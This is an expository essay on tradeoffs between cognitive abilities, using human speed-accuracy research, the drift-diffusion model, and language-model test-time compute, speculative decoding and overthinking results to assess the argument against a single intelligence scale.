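# Tradeoffs between cognitive abilities and the case against a single intelligence scale

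## The argument from tradeoffs and the terms it needs

A tradeoff exists when doing better on one measure requires doing worse on another, with everything else held fixed. The best-known example in the study of the mind is the tradeoff between speed and accuracy, because people who hurry make more mistakes. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have described many others, mostly one at a time and without drawing broad conclusions from them.

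Some writers argue that if getting better at one kind of thinking makes a mind worse at another, then no mind can be best at everything, and "more intelligent" doesn't refer to a single quantity. They reject the single intelligence scale, the idea that one number can rank all minds, so that any two minds are either equally intelligent or one is more intelligent than the other. The argument comes up most often in debates about artificial intelligence, because forecasts of machines far more intelligent than people seem to depend on such a scale.

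Kevin Kelly stated the argument in its plainest modern form in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay published on his blog The Technium in April 2017. Kelly objects to a graph in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that places intelligence on one line, like loudness in decibels, with a small animal near the bottom and a genius further up. He replies that nobody has evidence for the correct order of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus on that line. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, but is dim in other ways. Kelly instead proposes a large space of possible minds, each a different mixture of many kinds of cognition. He bases the tradeoff between these kinds on an engineering maxim that he applies to everything made or born, "You cannot optimize every dimension." He compares a do-everything mind to a Swiss army knife,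 which is passable at many jobs but worse at each than a tool made for it. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, though he allows that he could be wrong and that someone may yet discover a universal metric. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), he still holds that intelligence is not a ladder.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, published a more biological version of the argument in a July 2017 essay, now on his site, The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel asks the reader to imagine a "superorganism" fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says that anyone can define such an animal but nothing could build it, because a change that helps in one environment usually hurts in others. He argues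 that adapting a brain or a network to one problem likewise handicaps it at another, so specialists will always outcompete a generalist. He names his principle after the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about search algorithms, but doesn't rest his case on the proof. In a note added later, he concedes that single agents now do very well across multiple tasks and says he expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime, but he still maintains that true superintelligence is impossible.

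### The argument in steps

Put together, the two essays yield this chain:

1. Abilities trade off against one another.
2. So no mind is best at all of them.
3. So minds cannot be ranked on one scale.
4. So "far beyond human intelligence" has no meaning.

Each line needs its own support. The claim that abilities trade off is empirical, and the squirrel supports it less than it seems to. The squirrel shows that a mind can be strong in one respect and weak in another. It is still an open question whether its memory for acorns limits its other abilities, so that a squirrel with better reasoning would have to forget where its food is. In *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*, Garland, Downs and Ives say that a trade-off requires that one trait "cannot" increase without a decrease in the other, which is a stronger claim than that it does not.

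If abilities trade off, at least at the limit of what anyone could build, then more or less by definition no possible mind is best at all of them. But one of the minds that actually exist might still be better than all the others at everything, if the others fall well short of that limit.

Even if no mind is best at everything, it may still be possible to rank some minds above others. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates this with baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other things, yet every major-league center fielder is better at it than the reply's author because each is better at every component. Similarly, one mind can be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has many dimensions. But the example doesn't show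 how to rank two minds when each is better than the other in some respects.

The last line doesn't follow automatically either. Even without a scale that ranks every pair of minds, "far beyond human intelligence" could mean "much better than any human at every task". Kelly predicts that no such mind will exist, writing that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction can be true or false only if the phrase means something. Failures to build a machine that is better than humans at every task would support the prediction, but not the claim that the phrase is meaningless.

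Minds can also be hard to rank without any tradeoff. If skill at music and skill at geometry were unrelated, some people would still be ahead in one and behind in the other. A tradeoff would make the difficulty permanent, because no amount of improvement could then produce a mind that is best at both. Similarly, in ecology, Garland and colleagues write that without tradeoffs a single "superspecies" could be better than all its competitors at securing resources.

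### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

This section defines the remaining terms using an invented example, in which a mind has ten units of memory to divide between arithmetic and vocabulary. Each unit it uses for one of these abilities adds ten points to its score in that ability.

| Mind | Units available | Arithmetic | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 10, of which 3 idle | 40 | 30 |
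| D | 14 | 80 | 60 |

Mind A dominates mind B if A is at least as good at every task considered and better at one or more. In the table, A does not dominate B, because B has the larger vocabulary, and B does not dominate A. Both dominate C. Dominance depends on which tasks are considered. If the table included a third test on which C scored highest, neither A nor B would dominate C.

The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable ability profiles in which no ability can be raised without lowering another. With ten units, it consists of every pair of scores that adds up to 100. A and B are on it. C is inside it and could gain 30 points in vocabulary without losing any in arithmetic by using its idle memory. D has fourteen units, so it can score beyond the ten-unit frontier. D dominates A and B but faces the same tradeoff, since gaining ten points in arithmetic would still lower its vocabulary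 score by ten. So one mind can be better than another at everything even if every mind faces a tradeoff between abilities.

It is also easy to give A and B a single number each. Adding the scores gives both 100, but A leads 170 to 140 if arithmetic counts double, and B leads 160 to 130 if vocabulary does. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined "universal intelligence" in a similar way, as a weighted sum of an agent's performance over all environments. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) calls the assumption behind such sums "commensurability", meaning that all forms of intelligence can be meaningfully compared along one dimension or a few. Researchers make this assumption for convenience. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one capability number to each AI model, with the caveat that a model ahead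 in coding may be behind in another domain.

Biologists also apply the frontier to bodies and cells. *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* applies it to neurons, where the two tasks are saving energy and computing in the neuron's branches. A neuron is off the frontier if another neuron does both tasks better, and natural selection has probably eliminated it. The paper also describes an imaginary neuron that computes well but uses so little energy that no combination of parts could produce it, so it is impossible in the same way that D is for a mind with ten units.

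### A tradeoff inside one mind and a correlation across many

The obvious way to look for a tradeoff between two tasks is to test many people and see whether those who do well on one do badly on the other, but this can miss a real tradeoff or suggest one that doesn't exist.

Suppose six minds obey the memory rule above, in three pairs with four, eight and twelve units of memory. In the first pair, one mind scores 10 in arithmetic and 30 in vocabulary, and the other scores 30 and 10. The second pair scores 30 and 50, and 50 and 30. The third scores 50 and 70, and 70 and 50. Within each pair, the mind that scores twenty points higher in arithmetic scores twenty points lower in vocabulary. Across all six, though, the two scores correlate positively, at about 0.45, because a mind with more memory tends to do better at both. If all six had the same amount of memory and used all of it, the correlation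 would be −1.

Evolutionary biologists call this arithmetic the Y-model, after the fork where an organism divides the resources it has acquired. *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* explains that the negative correlation appears only when individuals differ more in how they divide their resources than in how much they have. That condition often doesn't hold. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* cites one meta-analysis in which studies of living organisms often found little or no sign of the predicted tradeoffs, and another that found a positive genetic correlation between survival and other traits where theory predicted a negative one.

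Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, apply this point to thinking. When people are rewarded for speed, their accuracy drops, which exposes the tradeoff. It may disappear when different people are compared under the same conditions, because some process information so much faster that they are both quicker and more accurate than the rest. Similarly, better signalling between neurons uses more energy, yet people with higher IQ scores tend to burn less glucose in the brain while solving easy problems. Del Giudice and Crespi suggest that intact, well-insulated nerve fibres explain both the higher scores and the lower glucose use, because they carry signals more faithfully and with less energy. For any given set of fibres, better signalling would still require more energy.

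The opposite error is to find a negative correlation and infer a tradeoff. *Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?*, published in Oikos, argues that ecologists should expect such correlations even without any constraint. If types are scattered at random over two traits and competition removes the less fit, the survivors lie along the upper right edge of the scatter. That edge almost always slopes downward, even though nothing prevented a type from being excellent at both. Anyone who studies only top performers runs the same risk. Measurement can also produce negative correlations. When Garland and colleagues converted three sets of unrelated random numbers into shares of a total, the shares were negatively correlated because they had to add up to one.

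So a correlation between two abilities across minds, positive or negative, is weak evidence about whether they trade off within a single mind. Better evidence comes from changing one ability in a mind and measuring the other, or from knowing the mechanism that links them.

### Three kinds of tradeoff

Mechanisms differ, and the differences decide how much a tradeoff can do for Kelly's argument.

A **budget tradeoff** exists because a mind must divide a finite resource (memory, energy, computation, training time) between abilities, as in the example with arithmetic and vocabulary. Garland and colleagues call these allocation constraints and add that the limit causes a tradeoff only if the organism is using all of the resource. For example, an animal near the equator that is active only by day has about twelve hours for everything it does. If it can meet its needs in much less time, it can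 forage longer without giving anything up.

A **setting tradeoff** comes from one adjustable setting, such as how long to think, which a mind can change from task to task. Del Giudice and Crespi's example is the decision threshold, the amount of evidence a mind gathers before deciding. Raising the threshold makes decisions more accurate but slower. Foraging animals do this when they notice signs of a predator, searching more slowly and carefully. Some individuals also stay at one end of the range permanently. "Bold" animals tend to decide faster and less accurately than others, and such a stable habit is easy to mistake for a difference in ability.

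A **limit tradeoff** follows from the task itself or from a theorem, and it remains however large the budget is. Del Giudice and Crespi describe one in feedback control. A thermostat that reacts more strongly to deviations gets better at cancelling slow temperature changes, such as those between day and night, but worse at handling fast ones, such as those from a second heater that someone switches on and off every few minutes. It may also start to oscillate wildly. The loss exactly matches the gain. It is a conjecture that anything so exact holds for living systems in general.

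Some cases fall between these kinds. Breeders shaped greyhounds for running and pit bulls for fighting, and the features that help a dog with one seem to hinder it at the other. Having a second dog would solve this problem, but giving one dog more food would not. Minds can sometimes use a similar solution. Del Giudice and Crespi note that mammals have one brain circuit that reacts to threats quickly but inaccurately and another that reacts slowly but accurately. Keeping both reduces the conflict between the two designs, but it requires more energy to maintain the extra tissue and a way to decide which circuit to trust. The tradeoff thus becomes partly a matter of resources.

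Proposed tradeoffs differ in their cause, which may be a divided resource, an adjustable setting, or something in the task. A negative correlation alone is not enough to identify the cause. Tradeoffs also differ in whether they hold between abilities or only between ways of using them. For example, a person who can hurry on Monday and take care on Tuesday could do either on both days, so the tradeoff applies to how they work each day and not to their abilities.

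The third question is whether more resources remove the tradeoff. "Remove" can mean two things. Extra resources may raise both abilities while the exchange between them stays as steep as before, as happened when D got its fourteen units. Or they may make the exchange less steep, so that a gain in one ability reduces the other by less. For most of the tradeoffs that Del Giudice and Crespi survey, there is not yet enough evidence to distinguish these two effects.

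## Speed against accuracy in human decisions

Psychologists have measured the tradeoff between speed and accuracy for more than a century. In 1911, Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and found that accuracy varied systematically with response time. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, credits Henmon with the first demonstration of the effect in choices. Later researchers found it in monkeys, bumblebees, and ant colonies choosing a new home.

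However, sorting answers after the fact doesn't hold other things fixed, such as how hard the questions are. Hard questions tend to get answers that are both slower and more often wrong, which can hide the tradeoff or even reverse it. Most experimenters ask people to be as fast and as accurate as possible, but as the psychologist Ward Edwards pointed out, that problem has no solution. Each person therefore decides how much speed to give up for accuracy.

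To measure the tradeoff, an experimenter has to push the same person toward speed on some trials and toward accuracy on others. The simplest way is to give instructions. The psychologist Paul Fitts used points. A fast, correct answer always earned one point and a slow, wrong one always lost one. To encourage speed, he deducted half a point for a slow, correct answer and only a tenth for a fast, wrong one. To encourage accuracy, he swapped those two penalties.

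### An experiment with moving dots

Dutilh, Annis and colleagues (2018), in *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, ran an experiment on speed and accuracy with twenty psychology students at the University of Basel. The students watched a cloud of 120 dots and pressed a button to show whether it was moving left or right. Some of the dots moved together, 20% on easy trials and 10% on hard ones, while the rest jumped about at random. After some practice, each student did 18 blocks of 156 trials. In ten blocks the instructions stressed speed, and any answer slower than 0.8 seconds brought up the message "too slow". In the other eight the instructions stressed accuracy, and a wrong answer brought up the message "error".

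| Trials | Instructions | Correct answers | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Speed | 85% | 0.49 s |
| Easy | Accuracy | 95% | 0.63 s |
| Hard | Speed | 75% | 0.52 s |
| Hard | Accuracy | 86% | 0.75 s |

Taking care raised accuracy by ten or eleven percentage points but took an extra 0.14 seconds on easy trials and 0.23 seconds on hard ones. But under the same instructions, students answered easy trials both faster and more accurately than hard ones. Students who hurried on easy trials were about as accurate as students who took care on hard ones, and a quarter of a second faster.

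The students also switched back and forth with little trouble. Throughout the two-hour session, the median response time was between 0.47 and 0.50 seconds in every speed block and between 0.61 and 0.67 seconds in every accuracy block. People can also switch from one trial to the next. Forstmann, Anwander and colleagues (2010), in *Cortico-striatal connections predict control over speed and accuracy in perceptual decision making*, showed nine people a cue for speed or accuracy before each trial, in a mixed order. The participants answered faster and less accurately after the speed cue.

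### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, a mathematical account of how people choose between two answers, explains both patterns in the table. Suppose the dots are moving right. The evidence for this is noisy, because at any instant more of the random dots may happen to move left than right.

In the model, a running total starts at zero. Evidence for the correct answer raises it, and evidence for the wrong answer lowers it. On average the total rises at a steady rate A, called the drift rate, while random noise of size c moves it up and down. The person answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds, +z for the correct answer or −z for the wrong one. An error happens when noise carries the total to −z first.

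For two equally likely answers, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give these formulas:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) · tanh(Az/c²)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The decision time leaves out the time it takes to see the dots and press the button, which researchers add separately. With the noise c set to 1, the formulas give:

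| Drift rate A | Threshold z | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2% | 2.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold makes decisions more accurate but slower. At a drift rate of 1, raising it from 1 to 2 cuts errors from 11.9% to 1.8%, because the noise has longer to average out, but the decision takes two and a half times as long. Raising it again to 3 adds about one more unit of time and prevents fewer than two more errors per hundred decisions. Better evidence, represented by a higher drift rate, improves both speed and accuracy. Doubling the drift rate with the threshold at 1 also cuts errors to 1.8%, and it shortens the decision from 0.76 units to 0.48.

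The error rate depends only on the product of the drift rate and the threshold. Someone whose drift rate doubles can therefore halve the threshold and keep the same error rate while deciding in a quarter of the time.

A model with several adjustable numbers can easily fit a few averages, so fitting the whole spread of response times is a better test. In the model, a lower drift rate delays the slowest answers about four times as much as the fastest ones, while a higher threshold delays them only about twice as much. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, tested this by varying how many dots moved together. Accuracy fell from 94% on the easiest trials to 58% on the hardest. The slowest responses were delayed by as much as 300 milliseconds and the fastest by less than 40, as the model predicts if difficulty changes the drift rate. Ratcliff and McKoon attribute the effect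 of speed and accuracy instructions to the threshold alone.

### Why a better decision rule can't remove the tradeoff

Weighing evidence badly cannot fully explain why people trade speed against accuracy. This follows from a theorem about the sequential probability ratio test, a procedure that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for deciding between two hypotheses with as little data as possible.

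Suppose someone draws cards from a very large deck that contains either two Ps for every Q or equal numbers of each. A P is 4/3 times as likely to come from the first kind of deck as from the second, and a Q is 2/3 times as likely. Wald's test starts at even odds, multiplies them by 4/3 for each P and by 2/3 for each Q, and stops when the odds pass a limit in either direction. It takes eight Ps in a row to pass odds of 9 to 1 and eleven to pass 19 to 1. When the psychologist Becker gave people a task much like this in 1958, their choices roughly matched the predictions of Wald's theory.

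Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any rule at least as accurate as Wald's test on both kinds of deck needs at least as many cards on average, whichever deck is the real one. Bogacz and colleagues show that Wald's test turns into the drift-diffusion model as the observations come more and more often, until they form a continuous stream. So a person who follows the model can make fewer errors with evidence of the same quality only by taking longer on average.

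This makes the curve itself a limit tradeoff. It comes from the noise, and without noise the lowest threshold would be as accurate as the highest. The theorem assumes, however, that the person knows exactly how likely each observation is under either hypothesis. It also counts observations without limiting how much a person can learn from each one, so someone who could take in two cards at a glance would need about half as many glances.

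The theorem also doesn't determine where the threshold should be, because that depends on how much errors and delays matter. Suppose a person wants as many correct answers per minute as possible. If each new question appears right after the last answer, it is better to answer quickly and accept more errors. If there is a long wait between questions, a little extra thought makes almost no difference to the total time. According to Heitz, people do adjust their speed this way, though even the most sensitive may need twenty trials to settle and some don't adjust at all.

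### Whether hurrying changes only the threshold

If hurrying only lowers the threshold, the tradeoff between speed and accuracy is purely a setting tradeoff for any given person and task. To test this, Forstmann and colleagues took a model closely related to the drift-diffusion model and fitted eight versions of it to their nine participants' answers. The versions differed in whether the threshold, the rate of accumulation and the time spent outside the decision could each change with the cue. After a penalty for extra adjustable numbers, the best version allowed only the threshold to change.

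Other results are messier. In a recognition memory study by Arnold, Bröder and Bayen, cited by Dutilh and colleagues, asking people to be more careful strongly affected the estimated threshold but also affected the estimated drift rate. Heitz and Jeffrey Schall recorded from single neurons in monkeys that had learned to search a display either quickly or accurately. Under pressure for speed, the neurons responded more strongly to what the monkey saw, which suggests that hurrying also changes how the brain takes in evidence. Their activity at the moment of decision was also higher, although a lower threshold should have made it lower. A change of threshold still fits the monkeys' behaviour well. It seems to summarise well what people and animals do when they hurry, but to describe what happens in their brains much less completely.

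### Drift rate and intelligence

Because people choose different thresholds, neither their speed nor their accuracy alone is a fair measure of how good they are at a task. Heitz and Randall Engle addressed this problem by testing people under deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. They compared people with high and low working memory capacity, meaning how much a person can hold in mind while doing something else. Participants had to name the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH. Both groups were guessing at the shortest response times, and they appeared equally accurate when they had enough time. In between, the high-capacity group's accuracy rose faster as response time increased, a difference that a comparison of only slow responses would have missed.

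In several experiments that Heitz reviews, larger doses of alcohol made accuracy rise more slowly as people took longer to decide. Because the researchers chose the doses, this is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups. A drunk person has to slow down to stay as accurate as before.

The drift rate also correlates positively with intelligence test scores and working memory capacity, according to repeated findings cited in *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* In *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, researchers estimated drift rates from five tasks, including comparing strings of letters and ignoring distracting information. A single statistical factor summarised the five drift rates well, and it correlated with every other ability factor in the study. People who take in evidence quickly in one simple task therefore tend to do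 so in others, a pattern that fits the wider positive correlations among mental abilities. These correlations don't show that a high drift rate causes high intelligence.

They also come from very simple choices. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-step decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, and most problems that people would call intellectually demanding take longer. More intelligent people can be slower on those problems. In *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed test results from 1,176 people. Those with higher intelligence scores did better on simple tests of processing speed, as in earlier research. But they took longer to reach correct answers on a 24-item test of pattern puzzles with no time limit, with a correlation of 0.50 between intelligence score and response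 time.

The puzzles get harder as the test goes on, and the test ends after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers might look slow only because they reach the hard puzzles. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared response times puzzle by puzzle. High scorers were faster on the first eight and slower on the other sixteen. This comparison may still be biased, because it includes only correct answers, and a low scorer who gets a hard puzzle right may have made a quick, lucky guess.

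It matters for Kelly's argument whether high scorers choose to take longer or have brains that can't hurry. Schirner and colleagues lean toward explaining the slowness by the brain's wiring. In their computer simulations of 650 of the participants' brains, more synchronised activity made decisions slower and more accurate. If wiring fixed a person's place on the tradeoff in this way, being good at hard problems might require being slow at easy ones. The data from the real brains give this little support. The degree to which activity in different brain regions rose and fell together at rest correlated only weakly (0.13) with the time people took on the puzzles, and essentially not at all (0.02) with intelligence. The high scorers were also fast on the easy puzzles, so they seem to have taken more time when the problems needed it.

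### Which part is a setting and which part is an ability

The threshold is mainly a setting, so two people with the same drift rate but different thresholds differ in caution, and neither is better at the task. Caution can still be a lasting habit. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* measured how consistent people's estimated thresholds and drift rates were over repeated sessions of a moving-dots task, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. The threshold scored 0.56 and the drift rate 0.73.

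People may differ in how well they can change the threshold. In Forstmann and colleagues' experiment, participants who changed it more between the two cues had stronger connections between two brain areas involved in controlling movement. The correlation was 0.93 in their nine participants and 0.76 in a separate group of twelve, but with so few people both figures are very uncertain.

The drift rate on a given task is an ability, and a higher one doesn't require trading speed for accuracy. If the noise is the same, a person with a drift rate of 2 can be both faster and more accurate than someone with a drift rate of 1, whatever threshold the second person chooses.

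More ability also makes the tradeoff less steep. Reducing errors from 11.9% to 1.8% takes an extra 1.17 units of time at a drift rate of 1, but only 0.29 at a drift rate of 2. Some tradeoff remains at any drift rate as long as the evidence is noisy.

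## Speed against accuracy in AI systems

Language models also trade speed for accuracy. They write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and every token takes computation. Researchers call the computation a model uses while answering test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several ways to use it, including more reasoning steps, more attempts, deeper search and more rounds of checking. Any gain in accuracy from these methods comes without changing the model itself.

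### Longer reasoning, votes and checkers

The most common way to trade speed for accuracy is to have the model reason at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts again. Many developers now offer an effort setting that lets users choose roughly how much the model reasons.

Another method is to have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. The answers differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt is independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, a vote of 25 is right 15% of the time. Adding attempts makes the model's most likely answer more likely to win, whether or not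 it is correct. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

If a program can reliably check each of a model's attempts, for example by running the code it wrote, a single correct attempt is enough. When each attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, a hundred independent attempts include at least one success 99% of the time. If the checker can also judge unfinished work, the system can search for a solution by extending the most promising partial solutions and dropping the rest.

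More attempts bring diminishing returns. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) summarises work by Brown and colleagues, who found that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

### One model at five levels of effort

Longer reasoning shows a similar pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026 with five levels of effort. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, ran all five through ten tests that cover office work, coding, science and factual knowledge, and combined the results into one index. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives these figures:

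| Effort | Index score | Tokens written per task | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 34 | 4,000 | 67 s | $0.26 |
| Medium | 39 | 8,000 | 131 s | $0.50 |
| High | 42 | 13,000 | 237 s | $0.81 |
| Extra high | 44 | 20,000 | 328 s | $1.18 |
| Max | 47 | 29,000 | 450 s | $1.99 |

With reasoning switched off, the model scores 28. Across the five levels, each doubling of the time adds about five points, so later points take longer to gain. Each point takes 13 extra seconds between low and medium, and about 40 between medium and max.

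Users can change the effort level from one question to the next, so this is a setting tradeoff, like the threshold in the drift-diffusion model. A model that answers quickly at low effort can still answer more accurately at max effort.

Sometimes more effort doesn't raise a model's score. SpaceX's model Grok 4.6 scores 44 at both high and extra high effort, although extra high takes 70 seconds longer per task and costs 25% more.

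### Computation and elapsed time

In the table, cost and time rise together because a single copy of the model writes a single text. Running many copies at once raises the cost but not the time. If a hundred copies of GPT-5.6 Sol attempt the same task at max effort, each on its own machine, they cost about $199 in total, a hundred times as much as one copy, but still finish in about 450 seconds. If one copy instead wrote a hundred times as many tokens, it would cost at least as much and take twelve and a half hours.

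Adding machines would do little to shorten those twelve and a half hours, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. The model can't start on the 500th token until it has the 499th. Better hardware can make each step faster but doesn't reduce the number of steps. Anthropic's customers can pay double for a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

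Using more computation can improve accuracy without adding delay only if the work divides into parts that don't need each other's results. Separate attempts at a puzzle can run at the same time, but a long proof in which every line uses the one before has to be worked out in order. Search with a checker falls in between, because the system can extend many partial solutions at once but has to judge them before it takes the next step.

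### Speculative decoding

One technique makes a model write faster without changing its accuracy at all. It is called speculative decoding, and *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) credits its standard form to two 2023 papers, by Chen and colleagues and by Leviathan and colleagues. It pairs the large model with a small, fast "draft" model and repeats four steps:

1. The draft model writes the next few tokens, say four, one after another.
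2. The large model reads all four at once and works out how likely it would have been to write each one. It can do this in a single pass because the tokens already exist.
3. The system goes through the four in order. It always accepts a token that the large model finds at least as likely as the draft model did. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to the large model's figure divided by the draft model's.
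4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and picks a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated, in proportion to how much it had underrated each one. If it accepts all four, the large model adds a fifth token from the same pass.

Suppose the text so far is "The sky is" and only three words could come next:

| Next word | Draft model | Large model | Drafted and accepted | Added after a rejection | Final probability |
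|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| clear | 50% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| grey | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The system accepts every draft of "blue" or "grey". Half of all drafts are "clear", and the system accepts these with probability 30/50, so accepted drafts of "clear" make up 30% of the total. It rejects the other 20% and always replaces them with "blue", the only word to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did. The final probabilities are exactly the large model's.

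This works for any pair of models. Suppose a token has probability p under the large model and q under the draft model. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) shows that the system drafts and accepts the token with probability min(p, q), the smaller of the two, and adds it after a rejection with probability max(0, p − q). These two probabilities always sum to p. If p is larger, the sum is q + (p − q), and if q is larger, it is p + 0.

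A bad draft model therefore can't make the answers worse, but it causes more rejections, which reduces the gain in speed. If the example's 80% acceptance rate held for all four drafted tokens, each pass of the large model would produce 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. *Lossless but Not Free* found that acceptance falls for tokens later in the draft, so the gain is smaller in practice.

The guarantee depends on choosing the replacement correctly. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that many systems take a shortcut and draw the replacement from the large model's ordinary probabilities. In the example, this shortcut would produce "blue" 52% of the time instead of 60%.

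Speculative decoding shows that a system can be slower than its accuracy requires. Adding a draft model to a large model makes it faster with no loss of accuracy, so the large model alone is inside the Pareto frontier if only speed and accuracy count. But the pair needs memory for a second model and wastes computation on drafts it discards. If computation counts too, neither arrangement dominates the other.

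### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can also make answers worse, which researchers call overthinking. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to cause it. In the simplest, the model reads that "you have an apple and an orange", followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of computer code, and is then asked how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With the irrelevant probabilities, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With the code, it fell to about 80%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five irrelevant statements about probabilities. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on that version.

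The evidence that longer reasoning caused the drop in accuracy is stronger for Opus 4 than for R1. Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length by requesting a certain amount and, separately, by sampling five answers to each question without mentioning length and sorting them from shortest to longest. Sorting gives weaker evidence, as it did with human response times, because a model may write more when its reasoning has already gone wrong. R1's large drop appeared only in the sorted answers, while Opus 4's appeared with both methods, so longer reasoning probably did cause Opus 4's drop.

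In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without reasoning, Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, which was the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it the habits and grades of eight or sixteen other students largely fixed this. Gema and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't reduce accuracy on four standard arithmetic benchmarks.

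Later researchers found that longer reasoning can lower accuracy on ordinary tests as well. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested R1-32B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek R1, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy rose from 41.4% with 2,000 tokens of reasoning to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000. That drop equals about five of the test's 198 questions. But at 16,000 tokens, nearly three answers changed from right to wrong for every one that changed from wrong to right.

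The drops were larger in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), which covers six models. The researchers stopped the reasoning at many points and had each model answer from there. Accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points below its peak, although most of the later steps left accuracy unchanged. These figures may exaggerate the loss, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true peak.

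There is no agreed explanation for why longer reasoning can lead to more errors. In work that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reviews, Wu and colleagues argue that each step risks a mistake and that mistakes accumulate. They also find that the best length of reasoning shrinks as models become more capable. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the errors to limits on how much earlier text a model can attend to. Part of the trouble is that models tend to reason far too long about simple problems and not enough about complex ones, according to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

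Leading models from 2026 still overthink on some tasks. SitePoint reports that Claude Opus 5 did best on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, at medium effort, scoring 53.4% on the main set of problems. But on a test of office work, the same model kept improving up to max effort. The Decoder reports that its rating there rose from 1470 at medium to 1720 at max, on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player with that lead would be expected to score about 81% against the other. *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*, a blog post based on Artificial Analysis' data, reports that max effort added about 87 hours to Opus 5's total working time on the broader index without improving its score. None of these tests repeats the fruit-counting task, so they don't show whether newer models still fail at it.

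When a model overthinks, there is no tradeoff between speed and accuracy, because lowering the effort improves both. This can't happen with Wald's test for choosing between two decks of cards, which weighs every card correctly, so waiting for stronger evidence can't make it less accurate. A language model can become less accurate by reasoning longer, because it can write a bad argument and then rely on it.

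### Exchanging training for time to answer

Developers can also use more computation to train a better model, which then needs less computation for each answer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured this tradeoff in programs that learned the board game Hex and searched ahead before each move. A program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much during play to be equally strong. This relationship held until the program no longer searched at all.

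Extra training happens once but reduces the computation needed for every later game. If the original training took as much computation as playing a million games, training ten times as much would add the equivalent of nine million games. Each later game would then use one fifteenth of the computation it did before, so the total saved would exceed the extra training after a little under ten million games.

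How much accuracy a language model gains from taking more time depends on the task and on how well the system can recognise a good answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which the system makes several attempts and a scoring program picks one. In this model, extra attempts are a better use of computation than extra training if the scoring program is good and the task is easy enough. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

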